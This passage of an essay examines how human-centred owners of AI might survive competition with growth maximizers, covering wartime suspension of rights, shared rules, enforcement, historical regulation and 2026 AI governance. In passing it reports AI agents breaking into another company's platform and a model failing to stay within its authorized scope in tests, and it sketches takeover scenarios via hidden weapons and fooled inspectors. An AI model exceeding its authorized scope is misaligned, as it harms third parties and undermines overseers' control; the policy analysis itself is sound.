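In *Forged Through Fire*, summarized in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth explain this expansion by the state's need for soldiers and workers. Medieval armies relied on a few armored horsemen, so aristocrats didn't have to share power with peasants. Gunpowder weapons required large infantries, and rulers had to concede rights to raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a paper that similarly argues that elites who needed conscripts began to provide public services and took less for themselves.

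*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) applies the idea to taxes, and argues that when the state sends poor men to die in war, people think it fair to tax the rich more. The top American income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), finds that top rates rose substantially in wars where more than 2% of the population served, and attributes progressive taxation to these wars rather than to democracy.

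Being needed for a war didn't always win people concessions from the state. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. Young women made most of Britain's shells, but women under 30 couldn't vote until 1928. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South still couldn't vote before 1965. War wasn't always necessary either, since Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War and gave women the vote at about the same time as Britain. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) adds that comparing countries can't establish why taxes rose after the wars, because so much else changed at once.

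The gains also depended on people remembering the sacrifice. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, supporters of high taxes on the rich lost ground as memories of the world wars faded. By 1988 the top American income tax rate was 28%.

I find the mobilization argument persuasive as an account of bargaining power but less convincing as a general law, because the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised huge armies without giving their people any say in government.

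### A contest without an armistice

A government that suspends a right thinks the right is holding it back and that suspending it will help. It may be wrong that the right is holding it back, as in the cases of the munitions hours and the internment. Owners with good AI should make fewer such mistakes, but they would still suspend rules that do slow them down, such as a ban on cooperation between arms makers, or a worker's freedom to choose a job while the state still needs workers.

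A state that suspends its values avoids the values tax only while it acts less on them. After a six-year war, it can return to them. Owners of AI may compete for much longer, with no armistice after which everyone can safely relax, and they may go through many emergencies. If a right has a 90% chance of being restored after each emergency, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. Higgs's ratchet, which looks tolerable after two world wars, would then matter a great deal.

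Machines would also weaken the bargaining power behind restoration. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), covering 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, finds that railways made mass armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less desirable. Ferejohn worries that automated warfare will make ordinary people less important to a country's defense, and that democracy could atrophy unless governments need them for something else. Attlee made his promise to the unions because the government needed skilled workers to accept new methods, a need it would not have had if automated factories had made its weapons.

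People can still write an end date into a suspension of rights before they agree to it. The 1939 Act was due to lapse after a year, and the government had to ask Parliament for each extension. But an end date protects a right only if those voting on the extension can safely refuse it, and in May 1940 hardly anyone in Parliament thought they could.

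## Rules that bind every competitor

In peacetime, governments have often imposed the same limit on all competitors, for example on factory hours or pollution. A limit that slows everyone equally doesn't change their relative positions, so a common rule could protect a value without any values tax. How well this works depends on whether the rule covers every rival and whether anyone can enforce it. A wartime government, for example, lifts rules because the enemy doesn't follow them.

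### Why a shared loss cancels

Suppose again that a human-centered owner has *H* units of influence and a growth maximizer has *G*. If a rule takes a fraction *c* of everyone's resources, the first owner's influence share becomes

(1 − *c*)*H* / ((1 − *c*)*H* + (1 − *c*)*G*) = *H*/(*H* + *G*),

which is what it was before. The same holds for growth. If a rule lowers every growth rate by two percentage points, the gap between any two rates stays the same.

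A rule often changes only what the growth maximizer does. An owner that already refuses to dump waste in rivers loses nothing when dumping becomes illegal, while its rival loses the growth advantage it got from dumping. From then on the refusal carries no values tax. But the rule doesn't restore the growth the owner lost earlier, and it doesn't remove the tax on the owner's other values.

A single rival that the rule doesn't cover can undo much of this. Suppose ten owners start out equal. Five are human-centered and follow a practice that lowers their growth from 10% to 8% a year, compounded continuously. The other five are growth maximizers. The table shows the human-centered owners' combined share of influence with no rule, with a rule that makes the practice compulsory for all but one of the growth maximizers, and with a rule that covers everyone.

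| Year | No rule | One rival uncovered | Everyone covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 12% | 31% | 50% |
| 200 | 2% | 8% | 50% |

The owner not covered by the rule goes from 10% of all influence to 86% in 200 years. In the long run, the incomplete rule only delays the decline of the human-centered owners by about 80 years. If the other nine owners could impose a charge that cut the tenth's growth by two percentage points, all ten would grow at 8% again.

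### Detection, penalties and places to hide

Even a rule that covers everyone on paper has to make breaking it unprofitable. As with the factory that could dump its waste, the expected fine has to exceed the gain. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine has to be more than five times the gain.

Penalties are a weak deterrent when breaking a rule could give an owner control of everything. Suppose an owner with 5% of all influence could take the rest by secretly building a banned weapon, but would lose all it has if inspectors found the weapon first. If it cheats, it ends up with everything whenever the inspectors fail, so on average it gains unless they succeed at least 95% of the time. For an owner with 1%, they would have to succeed at least 99% of the time. A harsher penalty can't help, because the owner can't lose more than it has.

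Inspectors can be fooled, as Assadi illustrates with a 2015 programming contest built around an imaginary disarmament treaty. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked harmless to expert judges but approved fake warheads. The winning program accepted an object containing very little nuclear material, which would have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

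Owners can also move to a place where the rule doesn't apply, or stay just below the size at which it takes effect. Several American AI laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Its developer would then escape the law without making the model weaker.

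### Stopping a minority, or taxing it

Christiano suggested that a majority could simply stop a minority, or it could tax savers to take back the advantage people gain by saving everything for the long run.

The effect of such a tax on competition depends on whether owners can deduct what they spend on people. Suppose all owners earn 10% a year, and human-centered owners spend 2% of their wealth on people each year while growth maximizers spend nothing. Their wealth grows at 8% and 10% respectively. A tax of 2% on everyone's wealth would lower these rates to 6% and 8% and leave the gap unchanged. But if owners could deduct their spending on people from the tax, only the growth maximizers would pay it. Every owner would then give up 2% a year, either to people or in tax, and both groups would grow at 8%.

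Both ideas require the majority to know what the minority is doing and to act in time. One commenter on Christiano's essay thought that current technology favors attackers so much that a group with 0.25% of the world's resources and a powerful AI could probably win. Both ideas also require growth maximizers to be the minority, because a majority of them could use the same powers against everyone else.

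### The Factory Acts

Britain's factory laws of 1802 and 1819 had no professional inspectors, and mill owners largely ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, and provided for four inspectors with the right to enter any mill. But four inspectors couldn't watch thousands of mills, and they had trouble establishing children's ages because England didn't begin civil registration of births until 1837.

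An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. Some owners responded by working them in relays, with staggered breaks that kept the mill running and made it hard to tell how long anyone had worked. After a court accepted the practice in 1850, Parliament set fixed times of day when women and teenagers could work, in exchange for a slightly longer working day.

British cotton mills kept growing after the Factory Acts shortened the working day, and they used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. The economist Nassau Senior had warned in 1837 that mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so a shorter day would ruin them. Better machines and growing demand explain much of the growth, and the industry might have grown even faster without the limits. Britain also led the world in cotton, so its mills had few foreign rivals that could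 exploit the restriction. Within Britain, the Acts slowed considerate and ruthless mill owners alike once inspectors could enforce the rules.

### Trade measures against ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. No parliament could compel countries to join, so the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them from 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Poorer members also got ten extra years and a fund to help them switch.

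Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's limits on trade with non-members, because once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining than staying out. Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as an example of states cooperating without a higher authority.

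The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was a relatively easy case because affordable substitutes soon became available, but somebody still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of undetected production, but a cheater in a fast contest over AI might win in less time.

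### Europe's charge on imported carbon

The European Union makes its heavy industry hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. On January 1, 2026, the EU began applying a matching charge to imports of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity to keep foreign producers from undercutting its own industry. Importers can deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad, so other governments have a reason to charge one themselves and keep the money.

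It is too early to say whether the charge works, because it is still tiny and importers can't buy the first certificates until February 2027. European producers still get most of their permits free, and the charge grows only as the free permits disappear. Suppose the EU's benchmark for a steel product is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a permit costs €75. The full charge would be €150 per tonne of steel, but for 2026 an importer whose steel meets the benchmark owes only 2.5% of that, or €3.75. The charge should reach its full level in 2034.

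Europe's carbon border charge also has gaps. A foreign company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing what it produces. And the charge doesn't help European exporters, who compete abroad with producers that pay nothing for carbon. A similar charge on services from badly supervised AI would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't easily tell how much supervision went into a piece of software.

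### Whether standards race down or up

Governments that compete for business might keep weakening their rules. Corporate tax is the clearest example. The average official rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25%. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum that let members collect the difference from companies whose home countries taxed them less. Like the Montreal Protocol, the plan left countries little to gain by staying out. But the United States, which had the most power to resist the rule, objected, and in January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

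Environmental standards have shown less of this pattern. Factories have moved to places with lax rules less often than many people expected. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards can spread. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits, and then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Vogel called this the *California effect*.

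The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about Europe in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She lists the conditions under which companies follow one jurisdiction's rules everywhere. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, the will to set strict ones, and targets that can't easily move, such as consumers. Making one version of a product must also be cheaper for companies than making several.

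AI meets the last condition only in part. A rule about how a company trains a model affects everyone who uses that model, because training a second one is expensive, but a rule about what the model may do for customers applies only where it is passed. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. The Brussels effect also depends on sales, so it does little to constrain a growth maximizer that uses its AI to run its own factories and never sells access to it.

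### One company at a time

For much of 2026, AI companies restrained themselves without common rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a change is predictable, because a company far ahead can pause for a while and keep its lead, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind.

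OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the platform of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). If a company's AI doubles in ability every four months by some measure, losing two weeks puts it about 8% behind. This is a level effect if the company then continues at its old pace. But a growth maximizer doesn't want AI that ignores its instructions either, so most of this delay looks like an alignment tax.

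Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for common limits in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two need other companies and governments to take part. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break antitrust law, which the United States had to relax for arms makers in 1942.

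### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the agreement's four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, outside auditors who check them, and an independent committee of each company's board that reviews the results.

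The accord fails most of the conditions for a rule that cancels a values tax. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry. Trump called it "morally binding," but a moral obligation doesn't constrain an owner who only maximizes growth.

The accord has since become somewhat more specific. Officials met the companies on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could improve detection if they publish what they find, but the accord still attaches no penalty to those findings.

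### Binding law in Europe and the American states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and requires independent audits.

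The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

The maximum fines in New York and Europe differ enormously. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's maximums. The European maximum for these developers is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies both sets of maximums to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue and a 20% chance of being caught.

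| Law | Largest fine | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| European Union | $600 million | $120 million |

New York's fines could still be enough to make companies comply with a duty that costs as little as filing a report, and a violation would also bring bad publicity. The state seems to be preparing to enforce the law. It opened its registration portal on November 10, and its attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit a week later.

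A more basic limitation is that these laws mostly require companies to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but gives it considerable freedom in writing it. A company that promises more must therefore do more than a rival that promises less, so the law could widen the gap between them. However, publishing the frameworks also helps customers and legislators notice which companies have promised little.

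The RAISE Act also doesn't cover every competitor. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover an owner that trains and uses its model only outside the state.

### State rules under pressure

It isn't clear whether American rules are getting stricter. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." In Utah, a bill much like New York's law died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*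 (2026).

Democrats have since won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is still unclear what they will do about AI. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors proposed making its requirements a national minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. That could allow a California effect.

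Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions. Even if it is right, a slowdown that affects all American AI companies equally wouldn't change their market shares relative to one another, though they could lose market share to companies abroad.

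The United States can try to slow foreign rivals by denying them chips. Lau and colleagues report a push in Congress for tighter export controls, after allegations that a data center company in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China. Such controls could work like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures if a country could get chips by accepting common rules, but controls that exclude a country whatever it does give it no reason to accept those rules.

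### Rules that favor incumbents

Companies sometimes want regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the Factory Act of 1833 had this effect. Water-powered mills needed long days when the river was high to make up for dry spells, so limits on hours hurt them more than they hurt steam-powered mills, which were generally larger. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on them when it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

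The cancellation argument assumes that a rule slows every company in proportion to its size, but paperwork places a proportionally larger burden on small companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% at one with $20 billion. The head of the same trade group warns in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that inconsistent state rules would burden small businesses most. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned about companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that serve as a "moat."

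New York's revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties. It also lets a small company that maximizes growth expand with fewer restrictions, so protecting newcomers conflicts with covering every rival. Duties that increase as a company grows would be a reasonable compromise, as long as companies grow slowly enough for regulators to keep up.

### Why a growth maximizer would agree

A growth maximizer has no reason of its own to give up a practice that helps it beat more scrupulous rivals. Those rivals could offer it compensation for stopping, but it would ask for at least as much influence as it was giving up, which would restore the advantage they were trying to remove.

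Excluding the uncovered owner from trade is more promising. In the example with ten owners, that owner gains two points of growth by staying outside the rule. If losing trade with the other nine would lower its growth by three points, it does better by accepting the rule. The threat of exclusion weakens as AI makes owners self-sufficient.

An owner that does agree may not keep its word. Assadi gives the example of two countries that both expect the first to win a war 60% of the time. They could avoid the war by splitting what they want 60 to 40, but the first country would then be stronger and might demand more. He discusses a proposal for climate treaties in which countries deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break the agreement. With a deposit, no one has to collect a fine from a sovereign state. But the parties still have to agree on who judges violations, and a deposit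 can't deter an owner that expects to win everything.

### The danger of enforcement

If nobody can persuade growth maximizers to accept limits, others may have to force them. Carlsmith writes that this could involve, for example, banning the creation of agents with locust-like values and limiting space colonization, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He finds these measures frightening, and compares an authority that imposed them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

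He worries partly about who would hold this power. People who support strong control imagine their favorite version of it, but they may get a dictatorship instead, or a society that stops learning because it suppresses every newcomer. The authority would also need great foresight, since competition goes on inside any organization, including the one that enforces the rules. A 1% chance each year that a tyrant takes over the enforcement agency adds up to about a 63% chance over a century.

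A well-meaning majority can do damage too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but that a minority values highly. It also expresses doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that such a system would last. Assadi is more concerned about what competition could do to human values, but accepts that trying to stop competition may be hopeless or create serious risks of its own.

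Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. He isn't certain that a locust world would be worthless, since locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and might be conscious. But he thinks the chance of a very bad result is high enough that people shouldn't allow unlimited competition.

One member of his audience suggested forbidding locusts and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith agreed that the problem is smaller if only a narrow range of values is dangerous, but said people would still have to check the other ways good values can lose, such as when their holders refuse to lie or steal. Another audience member pointed out that liberal democracies already place targeted limits on capitalism. Carlsmith largely accepted this, and said the right mix of freedom and control might be a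 boring but true answer. A third asked what would happen if a civilization that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith conceded that the restrained civilization would probably lose, though he suspects life is too rare for such a meeting to happen.

Enforcement also doesn't have to come from a central authority. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licenses and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved over by one each day, so that everybody had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. This is much easier in a small bay than among data centers on several continents, but owners of AI could similarly agree to inspect one another.

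The most intrusive monitoring may be necessary for only a few rules. Inspectors have to catch nearly every violation only when a single one could let a small owner take over, as with a decisive weapon. For rules on working hours or pollution, where each violation gives an owner only a small advantage, occasional inspections and large fines can be enough. An authority that policed only violations that could lead to a takeover would still hold great power, but it wouldn't need to know how everyone runs their factories.
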